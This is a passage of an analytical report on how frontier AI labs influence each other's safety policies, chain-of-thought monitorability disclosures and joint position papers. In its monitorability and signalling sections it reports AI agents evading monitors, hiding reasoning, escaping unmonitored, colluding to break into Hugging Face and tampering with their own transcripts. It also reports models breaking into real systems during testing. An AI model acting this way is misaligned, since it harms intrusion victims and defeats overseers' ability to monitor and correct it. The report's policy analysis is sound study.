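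OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about tracking persuasion as a risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut its tracked categories to three and dropped persuasion, and Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a category for harmful manipulation. If the two companies shared what they knew about this risk, they drew different conclusions from it.

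In one respect, Anthropic and OpenAI converged on weaker promises. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy allowed it to relax its own rules only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could also do so if another developer was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Six months later, according to The Decoder, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk did not increase. OpenAI may have copied the idea, but competition alone could have led both companies to it.

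Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also said that its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strictest security measures alone.

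The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July makes delays depend partly on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to hold back its own until it has a strong safety case. It also promises to delay if all the competitors with such models can make strong safety cases and its own protections fall short of theirs. Otherwise, it may still pause but hasn't promised to. In exchange, it publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks.

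Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought honest limits were better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, might now weaken their own without publishing anything in return. If so, influence between labs could reduce safety as well as improve it.

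In the new policy, Anthropic also comes close to promising to absorb spillovers. It says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and could introduce it at similar or lower cost. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its commitments about competitors apply, so the promise depends on rivals disclosing how their safeguards work.

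The choice of risk categories can have practical effects. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a Critical level for cyber-attacks, which covers models that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had recommended this kind of response three years earlier. Anthropic's policy at the time had no cyber threshold, so a similar result there would not have triggered a comparable rule.

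OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both a test result and an incident in which the company's models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. The 2023 paper had warned that badly managed tests could themselves cause harm, and had told evaluators to set up safety procedures. Staff from both companies had co-written the paper, but that apparently wasn't enough to make the warning effective.

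### Telling influence from a common cause

Two labs may adopt the same policy because one learned from the other, or because both responded to the same outside events. To distinguish these explanations, we need evidence that is much more likely under one than under the other. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{influence} \mid E)}{P(\text{common cause} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{influence})}{P(\text{common cause})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{influence})}{P(E \mid \text{common cause})},$$

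where $E$ is the evidence. This treats the two as the only possibilities, although in practice both could be partly true.

An example with invented numbers shows why the similarities in the first frameworks are only weak evidence of influence. Suppose influence and a common cause are equally likely at first. If a lab had a 95 percent chance of adopting a threshold for biological weapons under influence and a 90 percent chance under a common cause, finding that threshold would raise the probability of influence only from 50 to 51 percent. A threshold for political strategy is a more unusual choice. If the chances were 20 percent under influence and 2 percent under a common cause, finding one would raise the probability of influence from 50 to 91 percent. None of the three companies adopted one, which in this example would lower the probability from 50 to about 45 percent.

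Dated internal documents would be the most useful evidence. If Anthropic's or OpenAI's testing plan changed between January and March 2023, and the changes matched what people had discussed at the February workshop, it would be hard to credit the later summits with the changes. A list of participants would also help, because if the workshop spread the methods discussed there, companies that sent people should have adopted them earlier than similar companies that did not. Researchers could also ask the people who wrote the frameworks where each category came from, much as Laudel interviewed scientists about their collaborations.

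Individual tests may be easier to trace than whole policies. The 2023 paper describes "Make-me-say", a game that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was developing to measure manipulation, in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 system card reported results from a test called MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a codeword. The names and rules are so similar that coincidence is unlikely. OpenAI could have learned the game from one of Phuong's colleagues at the workshop or read about it in the paper, and the early history of its code might show which.

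## "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (2025) and whether the labs followed it

Dangerous capability evaluations measure a model's abilities, and a reasoning model's chain of thought can help developers find out what the model is trying to do. In July 2025 staff of five rival companies co-signed "Chain of Thought Monitorability", a position paper that asked developers to keep this reasoning readable. Two of its three requests concern published work, so outsiders can check fairly well whether the companies met them.

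### Why the reasoning is readable and might not stay so

Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to show what it is doing. The first is that models sometimes need to write out their reasoning. A transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, can do only a limited number of computation steps in a row before it has to produce another piece of text. To solve a problem that takes more steps, it must write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long division. The second is that models tend to think out loud even on tasks they could do without it.

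Models learn from human writing, so their chains of thought are mostly in ordinary language. In published tests, models that were about to misbehave wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". An automated monitor can flag such text, and the developer can then block or investigate the action.

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct results, and mostly don't reward or penalise the reasoning itself. The training therefore does little to make the reasoning look acceptable, so the reasoning can reveal more than the final answer. A developer could easily change this by rewarding reasoning that looks harmless, which may make the text look better without changing the model's behaviour. Much more training on results alone could also make the reasoning less readable as English. Companies might also adopt designs that do more of the reasoning without writing it down.

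Korbak and colleagues recommended monitoring in addition to other safeguards because they did not think it was sufficient alone. Some harmful acts require little reasoning, and a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" asks developers to create standard tests of how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The last request is mild, since a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training, but might also accept a small loss for a large improvement in the model's behaviour. The paper makes no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users, because publicity could push companies to tidy it up.

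### Two writers, three advisers and 36 others

The first two authors, Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, share equal credit. So do the three senior authors, listed last: Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. The other 36 are in alphabetical order, so their positions don't reflect what each of them did, and the paper has no contribution statement.

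In a recorded talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said he wrote the paper with Balesni, with advice from Baker, Mikulik and Shah. In a post quoted by VentureBeat, Baker thanked the people he had "worked closely with", then said he was excited that researchers at many institutions had collaborated and reached a consensus. Both accounts suggest a core group of about five people and a much larger group who were less involved.

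The core group of five people includes three pairs from rival labs (Baker with Shah, Baker with Mikulik, and Shah with Mikulik), while the full byline has 196 pairs from different companies. If only the core group worked closely together, counting every pair on the byline overstates the contact between companies by a factor of about 65. Shah and Mikulik are also doubtful evidence of contact between firms, because Mikulik worked at Google DeepMind, Shah's lab, before he joined Anthropic.

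Online discussion of the paper gives some idea of how involved the others were. On the forum LessWrong, one reader of Korbak and colleagues' post hoped the partnership would grow into something like the UN's climate panel. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 36, replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety organisation, was missing, and that his "understanding" was that nobody had invited its staff to be co-authors. So the organisers chose whom to invite, and at least one author was unsure whom they had asked.

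When a reader quoted a sentence from the paper's opening section, Shah replied that he had searched the paper for it without finding it and thought he disagreed with its general direction. Another reader told him where it was. His search had probably missed it because of a hyphen at a line break. Shah then accepted the argument in context, but wished the wording were slightly different and said the authors would surely disagree about some of the exact claims. If a senior author didn't recognise a sentence from the opening section, it's unlikely that all 36 others had considered every sentence. Most of their signatures probably mean that they agreed with the general argument.

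The paper also lists four endorsers separately: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. This suggests that the organisers expected authors to do more than agree with the paper, but nobody has published the requirement. Clara, the invented lab employee who sent a page of comments on a nearly finished draft, could plausibly have been listed as an author or an endorser.

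This case fits the idea of an outside organiser better than the previous ones. Google DeepMind staff apparently led the 2023 paper on evaluations, but the two people who wrote the 2025 text worked for organisations that test the labs' models. Six authors came from the UK AI Security Institute, as many as from OpenAI. Rival labs may find it easier to sign a draft from such an organisation than one from a competitor, since no lab has to adopt another's position.

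The institutions also emphasise the organiser in their own descriptions of the paper. The UK AI Security Institute lists the paper by Korbak and colleagues among its research publications. Google DeepMind (2025) cited it in December as an example of its work with the institute, then announced a wider partnership that includes sharing proprietary models, data and ideas. The partnership could transfer much more knowledge than a position paper does, and the institute could carry methods from one lab to another, as ARC Evals may have done.

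### What the labs had already published

VentureBeat reported that scientists at the four best-known labs had "abandoned their fierce corporate rivalry" to issue a joint warning. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, wrote that researchers were sounding the alarm. Baker was more matter-of-fact in a TechCrunch interview quoted by Futurism, calling a position paper a "mechanism" for getting more research and attention.

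To set aside their rivalry, the companies would have had to give each other something they had been keeping back. But the main results from the labs were already public:

- In March 2025 OpenAI published a study showing that monitors could catch misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and that penalising bad thoughts during training could teach a model to hide them. Five of OpenAI's six authors on the position paper had co-written it.
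- Anthropic had tested whether models admit to using hints about the right answer. According to VentureBeat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Four of Anthropic's five authors had worked on that study.
- Google DeepMind published a study eight days before the position paper, which found that models struggle to evade monitors when a task really requires a chain of thought. Three of its 11 authors had co-written it.
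- Meta's only author had co-written a paper on an open-source tool for protecting AI agents, which included checks on their reasoning.

So at least 13 of the 24 company authors had already published on the subject with their own colleagues. A researcher at a company with no author on the paper could have read all four studies.

Comparing the labs' results was still useful. Anthropic's figures look discouraging beside the other two labs' findings, but a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so the test may reveal little about tasks that require long reasoning. Korbak argued in his talk that researchers had overstated the problem by concentrating on tasks that didn't need a chain of thought. An argument like this might have come out of discussions between the labs, but someone who had read all the papers could also have made it.

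### Tests and system cards

The labs met the first request, for tests of monitorability, fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) appeared five months after the position paper, and Baker and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both. METR published early work on such tests in January 2026. But Korbak and colleagues had also asked developers to converge on standard tests, which they haven't done.

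The best evidence on the second request, to publish the results, comes from an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) updates a paper that Davies and Oliver Guest presented in July at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, and covers disclosures up to mid-October 2026. Davies and Bearman chose five things that developers should disclose and rated each company's disclosure as full, partial or absent.

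| Indicator | Question | What the three labs disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Access and design | Can qualified outsiders read the raw reasoning and check whether the model depends on it? | Partial for all three |
| Naturalness | Can a person follow the text? | Partial for all three. Google DeepMind's measure is closest to the one the audit recommends. |
| Faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation that produced the answer? | Partial for all three. Anthropic and OpenAI use different tests, and Google DeepMind covers the topic mainly in separate research. |
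| Detection | How much harmful behaviour does the monitor miss? | Partial for all three, with different tests |
| Uplift | How much better does a monitor do when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions? | Full for all three |

As a hypothetical example, if a monitor that sees only a model's actions catches 60 of 100 harmful runs and one that also reads its reasoning catches 85, the uplift is 25 percentage points. If the uplift fell to two points, whether because the reasoning had become uninformative or because monitoring actions had become good enough, the company would have little reason to protect the chain of thought.

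None of the 15 ratings is "not reported", which is a good result for a voluntary request about a year old. However, a partial rating can mean that a company tested in only one setting, or published the result in a research paper but not in the system card. Most of the figures come from the companies' private tests, so outsiders can't easily reproduce them or compare labs. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who have internal access.

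The disclosures contain a few hints that methods spread between labs. OpenAI was the first to report uplift as part of a normal model release, with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, published in October 2026, also compares monitors that see only actions, only reasoning, or both, which are the same comparisons OpenAI uses. This is a natural way to set up the test, so Google DeepMind may have thought of it independently, but it had time to read OpenAI's work first.

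All three companies also report how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought when told to. Korbak and colleagues had listed a similar question as open in 2025, and Korbak mentioned in his talk that a researcher he was mentoring was leading a project on it. A later paper by Korbak, OpenAI researchers such as Baker, and others found that models struggled to do this. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind took up the question because of that study, knowledge passed from OpenAI and its co-authors to two rivals, though only through a public paper.

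The audit doesn't cover any company without an author on the paper, such as xAI, which limits how far the companies' results can be credited to the paper. The three audited companies also supplied 22 of the 24 company authors and have some of the largest safety teams, so they were the most likely to publish such results even without the paper.

### What OpenAI did when monitorability fell

GPT-6 Astra was a hard test of the third request, to use the results in decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, listed a fall in monitorability among the most important facts about the launch. Astra could control its chain of thought better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors under adversarial testing.

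OpenAI's system card called the change in monitorability a "substantial decrease". The decrease appeared at most output lengths, according to a passage quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. But OpenAI said the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of the model hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

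OpenAI released the model anyway. It said Astra was better behaved overall, citing a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. Korbak and colleagues had asked for this kind of overall judgement, in which monitorability is one consideration among several. But OpenAI did not say how large a drop in monitorability would have made it delay the release, and the paper had not suggested a minimum. It's hard to think of a release that would clearly have violated the third request, as long as the developer said it had considered monitorability.

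OpenAI was also more open about the result than about its possible causes. Press reports suggested that Astra used a "looped transformer", a design that lets a model do more reasoning internally while keeping its chain of thought. OpenAI had not categorically confirmed this by the time of the audit. Such details are commercially sensitive, and Davies and Bearman expected developers to be much less willing to share the causes of poor monitorability than the test scores. Rivals who want to avoid the same loss of monitorability would probably learn more from the causes than from the scores.

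Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had signed the 2025 paper, and US Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the model. The reaction shows the difficulty with voluntary disclosure, since a company that had run fewer tests or published less would have attracted less criticism. Davies and Bearman hope that, with disclosure, a decline in monitorability will damage a company's reputation, but they accept that Astra's release suggests this may not be enough.

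Anthropic and Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, reported a decline. Anthropic raised similar concerns about its Mythos models and found that Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, although it still judged the reasoning legible and informative. Google DeepMind's safety team had already written in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that it was preparing for the loss of monitorability and expected to rely next on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to work even if the model is trying to get around them.

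The labs now use chain-of-thought monitoring more than they did, but the timing suggests a cause other than the paper. OpenAI said its monitor would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, had it been running. The attack came a year after six OpenAI staff signed the paper, which recommended investing in such monitoring. By September OpenAI was monitoring Astra and similar models throughout their internal use. The attack is a more likely reason for this than the paper, although earlier research meant that OpenAI had a monitor ready to extend.

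### Agreement before and after the paper

In part, "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (2025) publicly stated what OpenAI already believed and commonly practiced. When the paper came out, Pachocki told his followers that the potential of readable, faithful reasoning had significantly influenced OpenAI's reasoning models since o1-preview, which the company released in 2024.

In the LessWrong discussion, Jacob Hilton recalled that safety researchers used to favour process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good results. He quoted documents from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI that recommended it. In 2025, "Chain of Thought Monitorability" listed it among the things that might damage monitorability. Hilton thought researchers had changed their minds largely because rewarding results worked better, and he expected them to abandon a rule against training on the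 chain of thought just as fast once breaking it became useful.

Shah disputed the history. He remembered many people at OpenAI avoiding process supervision for safety reasons, and perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees favouring it. He still favoured it for some long tasks. Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, agreed with Shah's account and thought the earlier view had never had as much support as the 2025 paper.

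If Shah is right, the final text was a compromise. It warns that process supervision could damage monitorability, as OpenAI feared, but accepts that the benefits might justify it, which leaves room for Shah's view. This is the best sign in the paper that people from different labs influenced the text. They may have learned why their counterparts disagreed with them. That is useful to know, but it is far from an improvement in a rival's product.

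Kokotajlo wrote that the paper created common knowledge, meaning that each lab now knew the others understood the danger, but that it "doesn't commit anyone to anything". Common knowledge can still matter, because a lab that gives up some performance to keep its models' reasoning readable loses less if its rivals do the same, and so has more reason to do it if it believes they will.

The strongest evidence that the paper helped to set a norm came six months later, in the *Issue Brief* (2026) of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Forum cited the paper and turned its requests into recommended industry norms, including that developers publish monitorability tests and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It went further than the paper in some places, saying that, all else equal, developers should prefer designs that need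 a chain of thought for long reasoning until researchers have other ways of understanding models equally well. The Forum also preferred that developers not train the reasoning to "look nice".

A brief from an organisation of companies is better evidence of corporate agreement than a paper whose authors speak only for themselves. But the Forum added that other considerations could override several of its recommendations. Just over seven months later OpenAI, a founder of the Forum, released Astra. If reports about Astra's design are accurate, OpenAI went against the Forum's preference on architecture, or at least decided that something else outweighed it.

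The surviving norm is mostly about disclosure. All three labs measure monitorability and publish unfavourable results, and the paper probably deserves some credit for that, along with the Forum and the labs' own researchers. There is little evidence that it persuaded any lab to give up a more capable model. There is also little evidence that it led the labs to share private knowledge, since the central results were public before the paper appeared and the later methods were published openly.

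Several co-authors have since asked for more than they did in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying its design and taking it further. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki, his former colleague and co-author, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another co-author, proposed with colleagues that developers report how much reasoning their models can do without readable steps and that outsiders check the figures. Shah and Anca Dragan, co-authors from Google DeepMind, argued that developers should have to show that any move away from the chain of thought does not make a model harder to monitor, and that regulation might be needed to preserve transparent designs.

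## The 2026 paper on automated AI research and what a signature costs

Less than four weeks after OpenAI released Astra, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed another joint paper. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), he and 21 co-authors warned about automating AI research, which OpenAI is openly trying to do. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy released the paper on 28 September.

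Chan and colleagues note that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and think AI could do most AI research within a few years. Because these systems would help build better successors, progress could speed up until years of advances took months or less, which they call an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as long training runs might prevent it. They consider the evidence mixed but the danger serious, because such an explosion could outrun society's ability to adapt, weaken human control over AI and erode checks on power. They want governments to find out how far companies have automated their research, through mandatory reporting and perhaps auditors working inside the companies. They also want governments to develop ways of slowing the process, including international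 agreements, and to prepare emergency plans.

### Four company employees among 22 authors

Only four of the 22 authors list a company: Pachocki at OpenAI, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek at Anthropic. Korinek also lists the University of Virginia, so a database that allowed only one affiliation per author might count one Anthropic author instead of two.

Dawn Song lists only the University of California, Berkeley, as her affiliation, but Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that she is also Meta's vice president of AI research. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* had given her the same title in July. If Song is counted under Meta, nine of the 231 author pairs are from different companies, up from five.

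No author lists Google DeepMind, which had supplied more authors than any other company to the 2023 and 2025 papers. Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google for about a decade but has left. Ben Bariach, who lists only Oxford, has worked at Microsoft AI and Google DeepMind, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Ben Bariach*, which gives no dates. Song's case shows that a byline can leave out an employer, so we can safely conclude only that nobody signed as a Google DeepMind employee. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, in which lab employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, drew wider support, including from Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, according to Fortune (2026). But 267 of its first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026).

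Organisers outside the labs probably led the September paper. Its first author, Alan Chan, works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and its last, Sören Mindermann, at the Cambridge programme. Only these two have an asterisk beside their names. The acknowledgements list six people and GovAI staff but don't mention any lab. Clark was also Anthropic's only author on the 2023 paper about dangerous capabilities, so organisers may turn to him when they want someone from Anthropic.

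OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, according to Infocom, a Greek technology outlet.

### Signing in a personal capacity

The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reported that the authors signed in their own names, not as representatives of their employers (*Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*). This is common in the field, and the 2025 paper carried a similar note. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a 2026 lecture on the risk of an AI takeover. The introduction to the published version, Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), made clear that he was speaking only for himself.

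If a company had to stand behind every sentence of a paper, its lawyers and press officers would want to edit the text, which would presumably make it blander. A personal signature may therefore be better evidence of what someone believes than a company statement would be, though it is worse evidence of what the company will do.

Readers can easily miss the difference, because job titles tend to get more attention than disclaimers. Olson (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic, but did not mention that they were speaking for themselves. Someone who read only that article could reasonably have concluded that the three companies had issued a joint warning.

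### Evidence the labs had already published

The paper contains almost no facts about the labs that an outsider couldn't have found, which suggests that Chan and colleagues did not pool private data. Its main figures on Anthropic are that AI's share of approved code rose to over 80 percent by May 2026, and that by August AI was completing 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Both come from documents Anthropic had published, one of which Clark co-wrote. The descriptions of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI come from a METR report released in May. The paper cites OpenAI's system card for Astra's weaknesses.

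Their estimate of how many AI researchers a lab could run is more revealing. Following a published calculation, they assume that OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (small units of text) a day. In a test by METR researchers, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. That gives

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7},$$

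or 20 million researchers. They allow for the tokens per day of work being ten times higher or lower, so the range runs from two million to 200 million. Pachocki could presumably have found out how much text OpenAI's research agents produce in a day. The paper uses a public benchmark instead.

The same is true of the most important number in the argument, the return to research effort, $r$. In the paper's simplified model, software quality $A$ improves at the rate

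$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}, \qquad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta},$$

where $E$ is research labour, $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Once AI does all the research, $E$ grows in step with $A$, and progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1. Using published averages of 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

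But the averages come from three fields of AI research, and in two of them the 90 percent interval for $r$ includes values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The study behind the averages had to estimate research labour by counting people who had published papers, although OpenAI and Anthropic know how many researchers they employ and how much computing power each project uses. Chan and colleagues say better estimates require data on how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and that much of it exists only inside the companies. The group includes employees of those companies, and it asks governments to consider requiring the companies to report the data.

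They may have had no choice, since employees generally can't publish their employer's confidential data, whatever they think of the risk. Private conversations may also have shaped the text. The claim that some research staff at leading companies delegate all their coding to AI has no citation and may rest on what the authors had seen at work. Pachocki or Clark could also have told the academics that a guess was too high without giving the real figure. But the paper shows no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic learned anything about the other that it couldn't have read elsewhere. Olson mentions that both companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of model behavior that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Axios had revealed this shortly before the paper came out, but the paper doesn't mention it.

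### When a signal is worth believing

Outsiders could still learn something about a lab from its signature, even if nobody learned anything by writing the paper. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such an act carries information, using education as his example. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers they believe are productive and 1 to everyone else, but can't tell the two groups apart. Earning a degree takes effort equivalent to 1.5 in pay for an unproductive worker and 0.75 for a productive one. Since a degree raises pay by 1, only productive workers find it worthwhile, and employers can rely on it as a sign of productivity even if the courses taught nothing useful.

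The same reasoning applies to a lab that wants outsiders to believe it cares about safety. If $b$ is the benefit of being believed, and $c_S$ and $c_I$ are the costs of the act to a sincere and an insincere lab, the act separates the two when

$$c_S < b < c_I.$$

Suppose that a reputation for taking AI risk seriously is worth 10 to a lab, and that Alder deserves it but Birch doesn't. Each lab loses 1 by signing a position paper, so both sign, and readers can't tell from the byline which lab deserves the reputation. If an outside auditor read their internal records, Alder might lose 4 and Birch 15, because Birch has something to hide, so only Alder would agree to the audit.

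Signing the 2026 paper may have carried more political risk than signing most papers. It calls for international agreements, and Infocom reported that President Trump had told the United Nations that the US would reject any globalist plan for controlling AI. But a lab that planned to ignore the paper would run much the same risk as one that meant every word of it. The sincere lab might accept more risk because it wants the policies for their own sake, though one signature among 22 adds little to the chance of a treaty. Signing could even be attractive to an insincere lab, because the paper says the signatories' employers may be close to the most consequential technology in history, and that claim could appeal to investors.

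### Four kinds of cost

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the theory of costly signals to AI and distinguished four kinds. Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Sunk costs are incurred at the start and can't be recovered, like the price of a test facility. Installment costs are incurred over time, as when a company accepts continuing inspection. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but later actions can offset them. For example, a company that invests in interpretable models may eventually get a better product.

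These kinds of cost apply quite differently to a signature, a company commitment and a bad test result.

| Kind of cost | An employee signs a position paper | A company signs a commitment | A company publishes unflattering results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Weak, unless the author is prominent and the text is specific | Strong if outsiders can recognise a breach | Moderate, because readers will expect the same test next time |
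| Sunk | A few hours or days of work | Negotiation and legal review | The price of the tests, plus bad press |
| Installment | Almost none | Staff and safeguards for as long as the promise lasts | New tests for every model |
| Reducible | Almost none | Safeguards that may later attract customers | Testing tools that the company can reuse |

A company's signature isn't necessarily worth more than an employee's. In July 2026 OpenAI said in its own name that the world may need to pace AI's advance "at some point in the future", without saying when (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The labs' safety frameworks contain more specific promises, but Anthropic was still able to drop its pledge to pause.

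Publishing unflattering results usually comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, since a lab whose models behave badly has more to lose from honest tests. Chan and colleagues rely on such disclosures. They cite OpenAI's evidence that its recent models are harder to oversee, and published accounts of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately but coordinated, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. However, a lab can't easily hide a break-in that the victim knows about, so admitting to one is weaker evidence of a lab's honesty than publishing a bad result that nobody else could have discovered.

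A lab's other actions can also weaken a disclosure as a signal. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought OpenAI's candid system card for GPT-4 had worked poorly as a signal of its commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT a few months earlier had overshadowed it. They were more impressed that Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until a rival released a similar product, because this meant giving up a possible lead.

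### What a chief scientist puts at risk

This argument may underrate the signature of someone as senior as Pachocki. OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by 2028, and its chief scientist has asked governments to develop ways of restricting that work. In an earlier essay, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. If OpenAI now speeds up without better safeguards, reporters, recruits and his own staff can quote both texts to him. A chief scientist who privately thought the danger was nonsense would expect that embarrassment more often than one who meant what he signed, so the signature would satisfy Spence's condition, with Pachocki's reputation at stake. A public break with him would also damage OpenAI far more than a complaint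 from a junior employee would.

The paper might also create common knowledge among rivals, as Kokotajlo thought the 2025 paper had, and so influence them even if signing it required no sacrifice. If slowing down together is worth 10 to Alder, racing is worth 6 and slowing down alone is worth nothing, Alder should slow down when it sees more than a 60 percent chance that Birch will too. If seeing Birch's chief scientist on the same byline raises Alder's estimate from 55 to 65 percent, Alder will slow down instead of racing, even though the signature required almost no sacrifice.

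But racing is probably more profitable when the other lab slows down. If racing is then worth 8 to Birch instead of 6, Birch wants Alder to expect cooperation even if it intends to race, and would gladly let its chief scientist sign. Alder can learn from the byline that people at Birch understand the danger, but not what Birch will do about it. Labs can also learn this much without a joint paper. For example, Meta's chief AI officer later warned publicly that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI, in a post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A joint paper has the advantage that all its signers have accepted the same wording.

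Most of the detailed requests are things that policymakers "should consider", and no author promises anything on a lab's behalf, which makes backtracking harder to spot. GovAI's web summary, also called *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, is blunter and suggests "a speed limit on capabilities growth". The paper warns that badly designed rules could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. Pachocki could oppose almost any particular bill on those grounds without contradicting himself. He would find it hardest to explain opposing mandatory reporting in general, because the paper describes in some detail what companies should report and why outsiders can't otherwise get the data.

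Access for outsiders seems to persuade people more than signatures or company statements do. After METR reported from inside Anthropic later in 2026, many people changed their forecasts of AI progress. The blogger thezvi complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that they shouldn't have needed three people from METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. But it was reasonable to give METR's report more weight, because a lab can gain from exaggerating how quickly its research is speeding up, and the risk is much larger if it has let outsiders in to check.

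## Researchers who change employer

Frontier labs often hire from each other, and some papers list two rival labs as affiliations only because an author changed jobs. The mobility confound is the error of reading such a paper as evidence of cooperation between the labs. But hiring is also one of the main ways that knowledge passes between firms. A researcher hired from a rival may have spent years there, much longer than outside evaluators spend inside a lab. An analyst who excludes every paper affected by a move may therefore lose evidence of real spillovers.

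### How a move creates a joint paper

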